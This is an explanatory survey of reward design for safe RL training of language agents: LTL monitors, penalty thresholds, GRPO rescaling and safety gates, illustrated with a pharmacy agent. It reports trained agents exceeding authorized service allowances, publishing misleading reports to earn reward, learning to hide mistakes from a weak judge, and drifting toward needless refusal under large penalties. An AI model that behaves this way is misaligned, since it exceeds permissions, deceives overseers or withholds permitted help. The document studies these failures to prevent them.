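Some rules need more memory than a single yes-or-no violation flag. "Check the caller's identity before reading out the address" concerns the order of two events, each harmless alone. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers simulated driving, notes that developers cannot simply write such requirements as a fixed penalty on a state. It uses a monitor, a program that follows the sequence of events and issues a cost when the order goes wrong. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses these rules with operators such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". Software can turn each rule about a finite sequence into an automaton, as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) explains. An automaton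 is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads events one by one and accepts exactly the sequences that obey the rule; the violation flag is an automaton with two states.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, used such rules to train an agent that calls tools. One of their examples is $\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$, which requires a citation at some point after every search. In the same notation, a pharmacy could require a transfer to a pharmacist after every dose question. Their compliance score is the weighted share of rules the agent kept:

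$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO. Half the reward was for compliance, a quarter for the correct answer, and a quarter for closeness to a reference sequence of calls. On a benchmark of 360 tasks, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803.

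Before any such training, all seven larger models that Elkoussy and Perez tested were weakest at calling tools in the right order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of answers right but met only 15.3% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls. The tools in these tests did arithmetic under names like "tool_a", so it is unknown how far the gains from training carry over to work with customers. When Elkoussy and Perez used the same rules to block offending calls and issue a warning, rather than to train the models, compliance improved in five of the seven.

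For an unrecoverable harm, this score has the same flaw as the turn average. An agent that breaks one of twenty equally weighted rules scores 0.95, whether the rule concerned a greeting or a double dose. A developer can keep the logic but drop the average by having the most serious rules set flags when broken. Because the language accepts custom yes-or-no tests, a judge's verdict on what the agent said could also set a flag.

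### When the agent corrects itself

Suppose the reward is $u - \lambda f_T$, where $u$ is 1 for a correct delivery and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a flat penalty. Two turns after recommending the double dose, the agent could still warn the customer. The warning itself changes neither $u$ nor the flag, so it doesn't raise the reward, and the agent might lose the delivery if she hangs up to phone her doctor. A second piece of dangerous advice wouldn't lower the reward any further.

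Worst-turn scoring has the same gap. In the method of Cheng and colleagues, each step up to and including the worst one earns the worst step's score, and every later step earns zero. This makes sense for a proof that has already gone wrong, but the message after a mistake may be the one that matters most to a customer.

The flag can stay on if the scorer also keeps a second marker, $k$, which is 1 only when the agent has corrected every dangerous statement in time. With a credit $\beta$ for that, the reward becomes

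$$r = u - \lambda f_T + \beta k$$

With illustrative values of $\lambda = 3$ and $\beta = 1.5$, the pharmacy agent can receive six different scores:

| What the agent told the customer | Delivery right | Delivery wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never erred | 1 | 0 |
| Erred and corrected in time | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Erred and left it uncorrected | −2 | −3 |

For a correct delivery, the three rewards are 1, −0.5 and −2. They must decrease in that order, or the agent could gain by making an error and then correcting it, or by keeping quiet about one. The table is stricter and requires every score in one row to exceed every score in the row below. This means $\beta > 1$, so that a warning is worth giving even if it makes the delivery fail, and $\lambda > \beta + 1$, so that a corrected error never scores higher than a safe failure.

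A designer could reasonably reject that last condition. A timely correction prevents the harm, so the safety floor does not strictly require an agent that corrects itself to score less than one that books the wrong day. The case for requiring it is that corrections sometimes fail, because the customer may skim past the second message or remember only the first.

Some corrections should earn nothing:

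- A correction that comes after the reliance interval has closed. In training, that is usually when the conversation ends, because the agent has no later chance to reach her.
- A vague one. "Please consult a professional about medicines" doesn't withdraw the advice, whereas "Do not take two tablets tonight, I was wrong" does.
- A request that the wrong listener forget a disclosed address.

If the customer says she has already taken the tablets, telling her to seek urgent care cannot undo the original penalty, but it may limit the injury. The reward should treat this advice as a new obligation with its own smaller credit, because otherwise the agent would again have nothing to gain by giving it.

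The agent's incentive to admit an error also depends on how reliably the judge detects errors, because an admission draws attention to one the judge might have missed. Suppose the judge misses a share $m$ of uncorrected errors and scores those conversations as clean. For a correct delivery, keeping quiet then scores $m \cdot 1 + (1-m)(-2) = 3m - 2$ on average. A correction scores −0.5, which is better only if $m$ is below one half. If the judge misses more than half of uncorrected errors, this reward would train the agent to hide its mistakes.

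Another approach is to compare conversations directly instead of choosing numbers. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single score for each conversation tends to obscure the difference between refusing early and backing out late, after an unsafe step. In its method, a judge compares four attempts at the same task in pairs, and each attempt earns 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The judge can rank a corrected error between a clean conversation and an uncorrected one without anyone setting $\beta$. But the scores don't reflect severity, because an attempt that narrowly loses every comparison gets the same 0 as one that could have killed someone. Results varied by model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score on malicious tasks fell from 0.18 to 0.09, but for Phi-4 it rose from 0.06 to 0.09 as unnecessary refusals of harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%.

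### Which words the penalty falls on

Even with the right order of rewards, GRPO gives every word in a conversation the same advantage. Suppose eight conversations have correct deliveries, of which five are clean, one contains a corrected error and two contain uncorrected errors. With the rewards above, the advantages are about +0.73 for the clean conversations, −0.44 for the corrected one and −1.60 for the uncorrected ones. In the corrected conversation, the agent's warning gets the same −0.44 as its mistake, so this update directly lowers the probability of giving the warning.

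Over many groups, the agent still learns to correct its errors, because training lowers the probability of staying silent after an error more than the probability of warning the customer. But this takes many examples of both, and errors become rare as the agent improves. If a group contains only one error and the agent corrected it, training discourages the warning, and the group has no conversation in which the agent stayed silent to offset this. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which words deserve the reward or the blame.

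*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) attaches part of the reward to individual steps. Its agent answers questions by running web-style searches over a copy of Wikipedia. On deliberately harmful requests, unsafe search queries tended to accompany harmful answers, so the method scores each query as well as the answer. A language-model judge gives an unsafe answer −1.5 and a safe one 1 to 4 points for helpfulness. It also gives each safe query +1 and each unsafe query −3.5. Training multiplies the query scores by 0.01 and shrinks them slightly for later queries. Each score is applied to the last token of its query. With PPO, a reward influences only the words up to that point, so an unsafe query doesn't penalize a good answer that follows.

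They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary questions mixed with harmful requests and tested it on three sets of harmful requests: RRB, StrongREJECT and WildTeaming. The table gives the results in that order. WildTeaming uses prompts designed to trick a model.

| Reward in training | Harmful answers | Answers that involved a search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4%, 36.3%, 87.3% | 72.8%, 68.6%, 62.5% |
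| Safe and helpful answers, queries unscored | 8.9%, 5.8%, 3.6% | 41.9%, 27.9%, 31.5% |
| Safe and helpful answers, queries scored | 2.2%, 0.2%, 1.9% | 21.8%, 4.9%, 8.5% |

Most of the improvement came from scoring the final answer, but the query score reduced harm further on all three sets. Accuracy on ordinary trivia questions stayed at 54.9%. The agent avoided many unsafe queries by searching far less on harmful requests. The same judge model scored the agent in both training and testing, so the results may overstate the trained agent's safety.

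The query score is much too small to act as a safety floor. An unsafe first query lowers the agent's total score by 0.035, so an agent that makes one and then writes a safe answer worth 4 points still scores higher than an agent that searches safely and writes a safe answer worth 3. That may be acceptable for a search, which harms nobody until the agent uses the results, but the double-dose message does harm directly.

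### Penalizing the path and rewarding the outcome

Li and Shi (2026) combine several of these ideas in *RLVP*, subtitled "Penalize the Path, Reward the Outcome". Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and handles customer-service problems for users. Such an assistant can get a good result by phoning someone who has asked not to be called, and rewarding only the result encourages such calls.

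Their method keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a second signal for individual actions. A rule engine, an ordinary program with fixed rules, checks each action and the situation before it. If the action breaks a rule, its tokens receive a penalty $-\lambda$. If it meets an outstanding obligation, such as completing a required identity check, its tokens receive a credit $+\beta$. Training scales the two signals separately before adding them, so that neither dominates. A few scripted demonstrations show the agent obeying the rules, and once it does so reliably, training gradually removes the second signal.

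Because GRPO learns only from differences within a group, the path signal helps most when the outcomes are all alike. If $O$ is the outcome reward, $\Phi$ the path signal and $\beta$ here its weight, the variance of the total reward is

$$\operatorname{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \operatorname{Var}(O) + \beta^2 \operatorname{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta \operatorname{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

If all eight pharmacy conversations end with the right delivery but three contain dangerous advice, $\operatorname{Var}(O)$ and the covariance are zero while $\operatorname{Var}(\Phi)$ is positive, so the agent can still learn from the group. The same holds when every attempt fails.

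On small administration and customer-service tasks, Li and Shi set rules such as "read before you change" and "do not repeat a request that was just refused". Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. When models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained with the full method, nearly all episodes were free of violations and task success stayed high. On TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the full method averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 under outcome-only training. It also took about thirteen productive actions per episode instead of four, so it did not avoid violations simply by doing less. Both versions solved only about a tenth of the tasks (9.7% and 12.2%), so it is unclear whether the method would reduce harm as much in an agent that usually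 succeeds.

Other experiments tested parts of the method. On a chain of file tasks, agents needed twice as many episodes when the path signal was added to a single score for the whole episode instead of being applied to the responsible tokens. Removing the credit for met obligations made learning slower and less stable. The demonstrations mattered most when the agent never tried the right behaviour by itself. In one task, writing to a protected file silently failed unless the agent first read an access file and requested permission. Every method that relied on reward alone ended with no successes, but one demonstration was enough for the agent to succeed every time on new versions of the task.

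In the pharmacy example, the double-dose message would receive the $-\lambda$ and the warning would receive the $+\beta$, so the warning would no longer be penalized for the mistake. Li and Shi also advise penalizing harmful actions but never inaction, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid a penalty for unproductive steps is to take no steps at all. This favours rewarding a warning over penalizing each turn without one.

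Fading is harder to justify for unrecoverable harms. It stops the agent from adding needless compliant steps, but afterwards the reward no longer penalizes violations that make success easier. A developer could fade the credit for compliant steps and keep the penalty for violations.

The method did less well on the airline tasks of τ-bench. General rules about order led the agent to stop taking risky actions and fail. Rules drawn from the airline's own document, such as a ban on changing basic-economy bookings, prevented this but never beat outcome-only training. Task reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with outcome-only training and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the added rules. These figures measure completed tasks, not whether the rules prevented any harm.

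A fixed rule can recognize a missing identity check, but recognizing dangerous medical advice usually takes a judge. Li and Shi tried using the agent's own model as the judge in a consumer-service setting. It caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it flagged were false. Training with this judge left 0.94 violations per episode and no completed tasks, compared with 0.38 violations and 33% success for the fixed rule. The fixed rule's results were also erratic. Its success rate averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which means that one run succeeded and two failed. An AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's direction, which makes an independent replication especially valuable. A pharmacy could use a fixed rule that penalizes any message naming a medicine and a number of tablets, but that rule would also penalize an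 agent that correctly reads out the label.

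## How large a penalty must be, and what a very large one does

A penalty changes what an agent learns only if it changes which conversations score best. Let $V_s^*$ be the reward of the best conversation that breaks a rule, and $V_c^*$ the reward of the best one that keeps every rule. As Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, shows, a one-off penalty $\lambda$ makes compliance the better choice exactly when

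$$\lambda > V_s^* - V_c^*$$

In the pharmacy conversation this difference is zero. The agent can move the delivery and earn its point whether it recommends a double dose or sends the customer to a pharmacist, so even a tiny penalty is enough. But suppose the company adds up to half a point for the simulated customer's satisfaction, and she dislikes waiting for a pharmacist, so the dangerous conversation earns 1.5 and the safe one 1.2. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the dangerous conversation's reward to 1.3, which is still higher than the safe one's, but a penalty of 0.4 lowers it to 1.1.

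A safety floor puts every dangerous conversation below every safe one, which requires a penalty larger than this threshold. At 0.4, the double-dose conversation still scores 1.1, far above one in which the agent answered safely but booked the wrong day. This matters because training compares only the conversations the agent produces, and on a hard task the best safe one may not be among them. The penalty has to exceed the difference between the highest reward a dangerous conversation can earn before the penalty and the lowest reward a safe one can earn, which here is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. With a plain reward of 0 or 1, any penalty above 1 is enough.

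### When the agent controls only the odds

An agent chooses what it says, but much of what happens next depends on chance. If moving a customer's parcel earns a reward of 1, and 30% of customers hang up before the parcel is moved when the agent mentions a pharmacist, the safe answer earns 0.7 on average and the dangerous one earns 1. The penalty for the dangerous answer must then exceed 0.3, even if the reward includes no satisfaction score.

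The threshold rises steeply when a habit causes harm only now and then. In the earlier comparison, a penalty of 50 left agent B ahead of agent A, because B completed 60 more tasks for one more dangerous answer. Only a penalty above 60 would have put A first. In general, if one way of behaving raises the success rate by $\Delta u$ and the rate of harm by $\Delta p$, the penalty must satisfy

$$\lambda > \frac{\Delta u}{\Delta p}$$

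A penalty of 2 ranks every dangerous conversation last but still favours B, the less safe habit. A safety floor for single conversations therefore doesn't guarantee that training will favour the safer habit.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that is large enough whatever the task rewards. They study agents that move through a set of states until they reach a safe or an unsafe ending. If each step earns between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, they set the score for an unsafe ending just below

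$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

Here $D$ is the longest average time that any policy takes to reach an ending. $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending, from 0 (not at all) to 1. If each step earns between −1 and 0 and $D$ is 10, the penalty score must be below −10 when $C = 1$ and below −500 when $C = 0.02$. When $C = 0$, no penalty helps, because the agent cannot change the chance of a safe ending.

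The role of $D$ is clearest in their smallest example. Each step loses one point, and an unsafe ending is closer than the goal. If the unsafe ending scores −1, the best policy goes there to save steps, and a penalty larger than 2 is needed to prevent this. A company that deducts points for every turn to keep conversations short could give its agent the same incentive to answer a question about a dose quickly.

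A delay before the harm can also raise the threshold. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that for a deterministic system in which failure follows within a bounded time, some finite penalty always makes the best behaviour safe. Their sufficient penalty grows exponentially with the ratio between that time and how far ahead the agent looks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a similar bound. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, an unsafe action leads to failure within $H^*$ steps, and the agent discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$, then the cost charged at every step after failure must exceed

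$$\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, the minimum penalty is about 0.11 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and failure comes within 10 steps, and about 7.2 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and failure comes within 20. GRPO with one score for the whole conversation does not discount later turns, so the delay between turn 4 and the end does not weaken the penalty. If a developer added such a discount, the penalty would again need to be larger to offset the delay.

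Massiani and colleagues also prove that raising a penalty above the threshold doesn't change the best behaviour, however large the penalty becomes. But they warn that in practice very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties for stepping into lava made an agent take longer to learn in a grid world where a quarter of its moves were random.

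### A penalty of 1, tested on a language agent

Shen tested a modest penalty on a language model, using tasks in which breaking a rule provably increases the reward. A program first runs two reference solutions with the tools the agent will have: one that reaches the basic goal and keeps every rule, and one that breaks a rule and earns more than any compliant solution could. In one task, where the agent must release billing software, no compliant solution can earn more than 0.87, but one that uses an external service without permission and publishes outdated evidence earns 0.91. The threshold for that task is therefore at least 0.04. A penalty of 1 lowers the violating solution's reward to −0.09.

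Shen used GRPO to train the agent, a small open model called Qwen3.5-4B. Some runs used only the task reward. Others subtracted 1 if the history contained any violation, regardless of how many there were or what the agent did afterwards. In both cases, the agent's instructions included the rules.

In the main comparison, the agent must complete a set of computing jobs. It can run them locally or send requests to an outside service, up to an authorized allowance. The tools do not enforce the allowance, and extra requests get more real work done, so the task reward measures the work accurately but does not reflect whether the requests were authorized. Shen gave each of 24 job sets two allowances, one restrictive and one generous, and ran the agent twice under each, for 48 attempts per column and allowance.

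| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, small allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Violation that out-earned every compliant solution, small allowance | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Goal met with no violation, small allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Real work done, small allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Real work done, large allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

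Training on the task reward alone nearly tripled the share of attempts with a violation. Adding the penalty reduced that share to well below its starting level, and the agent still learned to do more work when it had permission. In one pair of attempts, it used 9 requests under the small allowance and 17 under the large one. Under the large allowance, where nothing prevented it from doing the work, the penalized agent did slightly less than the agent trained on the task reward alone (0.965 against 0.999). The drop was larger under the small allowance, from 0.908 to 0.689, but most of the lost work had depended on requests the agent should never have sent.

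The penalized agent still broke the rule in 4 of 48 attempts, but none of those violations earned more reward than the best compliant solution would have. The incentive was already right in those cases, but the agent had not learned to follow it. A larger penalty might speed up that learning, but this does not follow from the threshold.

In another task, the reward comes from a report the agent publishes about its own repairs. Training on that reward alone led to violations in all 48 restricted attempts, and real repair work fell to 0.072. With the penalty, there were no violations and real repair work reached 0.808. The penalty improved the work here because the agent could no longer gain reward from a misleading report.

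#### A minority of tempting tasks is enough

Shen trained agents on the task reward alone and varied the share of training tasks in which breaking the rule increased that reward. Including tasks without this conflict delayed the habit of breaking the rule but did not prevent it. After the same amount of training, the agent made profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts at the computing jobs when 25% of its training tasks had the conflict, and in 81.3% when all of them did. With further training, the agent on the 25% mixture reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

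Tests before training may give little warning that a model will break a rule afterward. On nine job sets where the untrained model had not broken the rule in any of 36 attempts, the model broke it in 32 of 36 after training on the task reward.

#### New rules and old habits

Shen also tested the penalized agent on release tasks it had not been trained on, in which the owner changes the requirements midway. A report that was valid at first no longer counts, and the agent has to renew it before publishing. The penalized agent finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone and 67.2% for the untrained model. All three did all of the real work. The benefit was smaller when permission to use an outside service also came and went. The penalized agent then finished without a violation in 56.3% of attempts, compared with 45.3% for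 the task-reward agent and 42.2% for the untrained model, so it still broke a rule about 44% of the time.

The penalty was much less effective on an agent that had already learned to break the rules. Shen continued training one such agent with and without the penalty. On the computing jobs, the agent violated the allowance in 44 of 48 attempts without the penalty and in 34 with it. On two related tasks, the penalty reduced violations from 43 to 31 and from 46 to 35. Longer training might have removed more violations, but a company that plans to use a penalty has good reason to include it from the start.

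These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and deliberately simple tasks. Shen notes that stronger models may start out safer, and that nobody has tested whether the increase in violations grows or shrinks with model size. The tasks involve no customers, and a program detects every violation from the recorded actions. Detecting dangerous medical advice would need a judge that can err, which changes the threshold. All the penalized runs used a penalty of 1, so the results don't show what a much larger penalty would do.

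### The proof that an infinite penalty gives certain safety

*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for very large penalties. The system it describes supports people in emotional distress. A small network chooses one of ten counselling strategies, such as examining the evidence for a belief, and a language model learns to write replies that follow the chosen strategy. If the person is at high risk of suicide or self-harm, the safe strategy is crisis intervention, and any other choice incurs a penalty $P$.

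Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the system expects after choosing strategy $a$ in situation $s$. The proof assumes that the system picks strategies at random, with better ones more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. Raising $P$ lowers the expected reward of every unsafe strategy by at least the amount of the increase and does not change the immediate reward of the safe strategy. The gap between the safe strategy and the unsafe ones therefore grows without limit, and the probability of choosing the safe strategy approaches 1.

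Infinity does little work in this formula. With nine unsafe strategies that all trail by 5 points and a temperature of 1, the safe one already has a probability of 94%, and with a gap of 10 it has 99.96%. The result depends on five assumptions:

- All rewards other than the penalty are bounded.
- The number of possible actions is finite.
- Each high-risk situation has a single safe action that would earn the most immediately even without the penalty.
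- The penalty affects only the immediate reward of unsafe actions, and never what happens next or the reward for safe ones.
- The temperature stays fixed as the penalty grows.

A service agent meets few of these conditions. It composes messages freely instead of choosing from ten fixed options, so the number of unsafe replies is enormous, and many different replies are safe. The third assumption excludes the difficult case, where the unsafe answer would otherwise earn more and a penalty matters most. The proof also assumes that the system has accurate values for $Q$ and knows which situations are high-risk. In practice, a customer asking about a parcel may mention missing a dose of medication, and no label marks that conversation as high-risk.

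Zhong and colleagues offer the proof as motivation for their reward, not as a guarantee, and their own training departs from it. They penalized a missed crisis by 1 and an unnecessary crisis intervention by 2, and they rewarded a correct intervention with 4. The network also kept making one choice in ten at random to explore, so with ten strategies, about 9% of its choices in a crisis would be unsafe during training, however large the penalty.

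The trained network chose crisis intervention in 80.7% of 938 high-risk test cases, missing about 180. It gave that strategy the highest value in 90.8% of cases. The safety term in the reward clearly helped, but it left the right response far from certain. One version of the finished language model failed to recognize 31% of high-risk cases with the term and 64% without it.

### What GRPO does with a large penalty

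The proof needs the penalty to reach the policy at full size, but GRPO rescales every group of scores. Suppose that in eight conversations on one task, four succeed and score 1, three fail safely and score 0, and one contains the double-dose advice. That one also ended with the right delivery, so a penalty of 2 gives it −1 and a penalty of 11 gives it −10. At −1, the group has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.70. At −10, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation about 3.53. The advantages are then:

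| Score of the dangerous conversation | Each success | Each safe failure | Dangerous conversation | Gap between success and safe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| −2 | +0.77 | −0.26 | −2.32 | 1.03 |
| −4 | +0.63 | 0 | −2.53 | 0.63 |
| −10 | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| −100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |

Changing the score from −1 to −10 barely strengthens the push against the dangerous advice. One conversation in a group of eight can never have an advantage below $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, because a more extreme score also increases the standard deviation that divides it. The difference in advantage between booking the right day and booking the wrong one shrinks to a fifth of what it was, and at −100 it is almost zero.

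The advantage of a safe failure also changes sign. With a penalty of −1, training discourages the conversations in which the agent entered the wrong day, but with a penalty of −10 it encourages them, because they are now better than the group's average. An agent that says "I can't help with that" and moves no parcel receives the same +0.21, so a very large penalty can reward giving up, which is one possible cause of over-refusal.

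An outcome that training encourages can still become rarer, because successes are encouraged more and all the probabilities must add up to one. In a simple calculation that treats success, safe failure and danger as three separate options, safe failures still become rarer with a penalty of −10, but at about a tenth of the rate with −1. With a penalty of −100, they become more common. The penalty's effect should fade once the dangerous advice stops appearing, since a group without it contains only scores of 1 and 0. It persists on tasks that keep producing an occasional violation.

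The sign changes when the group's mean reward falls below zero. With four successes and one dangerous conversation, this happens when the penalty is below −4. With only one success, it happens when the penalty is below −1, so as the penalty grows, training starts to reward failure on the hardest tasks first.

In some groups, the size of the penalty has no effect. If all eight deliveries are right and one conversation contains the dangerous advice, that conversation's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1,000. If all eight conversations contain the advice and all eight deliveries are right, every advantage is zero. A developer who calculated that agent B's habit requires a penalty above 60 therefore can't get the intended effect simply by setting the penalty to 61 in the reward.

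### Ways to keep the signals apart

A developer can limit the penalty before GRPO rescales it, leave out the division, or rescale success and safety separately. For the group in which the dangerous conversation scores −10, the advantages become:

| Method | Each success | Each safe failure | Dangerous conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 |
| Score clipped at −1 first | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
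| No division | +1.75 | +0.75 | −9.25 |
| Success and safety scaled separately | +1.15 | −0.91 | −1.87 |

The simplest remedy is to clip the scores, so that every score below −1 becomes −1. The dangerous conversation still ranks last. The clipping must happen before the rescaling, because limiting the advantage afterwards to, say, −2 changes only the dangerous conversation's advantage and leaves successes at +0.50 and safe failures at +0.21. GRPO's usual clipping of word probabilities doesn't restore the gap between successes and safe failures either. However, clipping scores makes one injured customer count the same as a hundred. A developer could keep some of the difference by spreading grades of harm over a narrow range, such as −1 to −2.

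Leaving out the division keeps the gap between success and safe failure at 1, however large the penalty is. But safe failures still get a positive advantage, because their reward is above the mean. The dangerous conversation now has an advantage of −9.25, so it can dominate the update.

The separate scaling comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*. They noticed that when a developer adds several rewards together, GRPO can give the same advantages to groups that differ in important ways. With two conversations and two yes-or-no rewards, a conversation that earns both looks no better than one that earns a single reward, provided the other conversation earns nothing. Their method normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds the results with weights:

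$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_1)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1)} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_2)}{\operatorname{std}(r_2)}$$

It then rescales all the advantages in the training batch together to keep the updates steady in size. Li and Shi treat their outcome and path signals similarly.

For the pharmacy, $r_1$ would be 1 for a correct delivery, and $r_2$ would be −1 for a conversation with dangerous advice and 0 for any other. The size of the penalty then cancels out, and the weight $w_2$ determines how much dangerous advice counts instead. The table uses equal weights, and the result looks good. Successful conversations have by far the highest advantage, and safe failures have a negative advantage but stay above the dangerous conversation.

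Equal weights do not always preserve a safety floor, however. Suppose seven of the eight deliveries are right, four of those seven conversations contain the double-dose advice, and the eighth is a safe failure. Failure is rarer than danger in this group, so the normalization exaggerates it. The safe failure gets −1.65 and each dangerous conversation gets −0.62, which wrongly ranks the dangerous conversations above the safe failure. Ordinary GRPO never reverses an order, because it subtracts the same number from every conversation's reward and divides every result by the same number.

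A larger weight on safety fixes this. When both signals are yes-or-no, a group of $G$ conversations always keeps the right order if $w_1 = 1$ and

$$w_2 > \frac{G}{2\sqrt{G-1}}$$

The weight must exceed about 1.5 for eight conversations and about 2.1 for sixteen. A very large weight brings back the earlier problem. In the group shown in the table, safe failures get a positive advantage once $w_2$ passes 3.4. On a harder task with one success, six safe failures and one dangerous failure, safe failures get a positive advantage as soon as $w_2$ passes 1, although success stays about 3 points ahead before the final rescaling.

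Experiments with separate scaling are encouraging but do not involve safety. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Over five runs, separate scaling averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted answers, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for ordinary GRPO. Removing the division gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers, so that remedy can fail badly. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used separate scaling to train a search agent.

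Weights may also have less influence in practice than the formula suggests. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers short, which is easier. Reducing the weight on shortness from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. A service agent that finds it easier to refuse than to help could respond just as unevenly to its weights. The model responded more predictably when Liu and colleagues gave the reward for shortness only if the answer was also correct.

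## Gates that cancel the reward when a safety rule is broken

Liu and colleagues used a gate in their last experiment, where the model earned the reward for a short answer only if the answer was also correct. A safety gate likewise cancels the pharmacy agent's entire reward for moving the delivery if the agent also told the customer to double her dose.

### Three forms of gate

A hard gate sets the reward to zero if any safety criterion fails. Dent (2026), in *HealthCraft*, a set of simulated emergency-medicine tasks for agents, defines one for a checklist $C$ of yes-or-no criteria, of which a subset $C_{\text{safety}}$ is safety-critical. If $\text{sat}(c,\tau)$ is 1 when the conversation $\tau$ meets criterion $c$ and 0 when it does not, the reward is

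$$r(\tau) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any } c \in C_{\text{safety}} \text{ has } \text{sat}(c,\tau)=0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{|C|}\displaystyle\sum_{c\in C}\text{sat}(c,\tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that meets ten of eleven criteria scores 0.91 if the missing one is ordinary, and 0 if it is safety-critical.

A soft gate multiplies the rest of the reward by a graded safety score. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the one OpenAI used for GPT-5. With a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, the reward is

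$$r = h \cdot s$$

A veto is a hard gate inside a scored checklist. Most criteria add to the score as usual, but a few can cancel it. In the version of Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, $r(y)$ is the share of all criteria that the answer $y$ meets, and $s_k(y)$ is 1 if it meets veto criterion $k$ and 0 if not:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y) = r(y)\prod_{k \in \text{vetoes}} s_k(y)$$

All three multiply factors instead of subtracting a penalty, so once one factor is zero, good work elsewhere cannot raise the score. Suppose the pharmacy awards up to 5 points for customer satisfaction plus 1 for the delivery. With a penalty of 2, a dangerous conversation that pleased the customer earns 1 + 5 − 2 = 4, while a safe one that annoyed her earns 1. With a hard gate, the dangerous conversation earns 0.

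A soft gate gives this protection only when $s$ is 0. A very helpful answer with a borderline safety score ($h = 1$, $s = 0.5$) gets a reward of 0.5, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.4 gets only 0.4. So a developer who uses a soft gate has to make sure the judge gives a 0, not a 0.5, to anything that could cause an unrecoverable harm.

### Safe-completions: helpfulness multiplied by safety

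OpenAI had trained earlier models, such as o3, to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This made them sensitive to wording. o3 answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when the same question was worded to sound more malicious. Yuan and colleagues judged the answer instead of the request. The safety score measures how well the answer follows the content rules for its topic, with intermediate values for borderline, low-severity violations.

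The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal and offers a safe alternative. Without credit for this indirect help, the agent would have little reason to prefer a refusal to dangerous advice, because the reward is the product of $h$ and $s$. If the pharmacy agent answers the dose question with only "I can't help with that", $h$ is close to 0 and the reward is about the same as for the double-dose advice, whose $s$ is 0. If it tells the customer not to double the dose and connects her to a pharmacist, $h$ and $s$ are both high.

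Both scores use only the prompt and the final response. In the pharmacy conversation, the final response confirms a delivery on Thursday, so its safety score would be 1. To use this reward for a service agent, a company would have to score every turn and use the lowest score as $s$, or have a judge read the whole conversation.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. They kept the architecture and the other training data the same. They ran both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness, on a scale of 1 to 4, than the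 refusal-trained version's.

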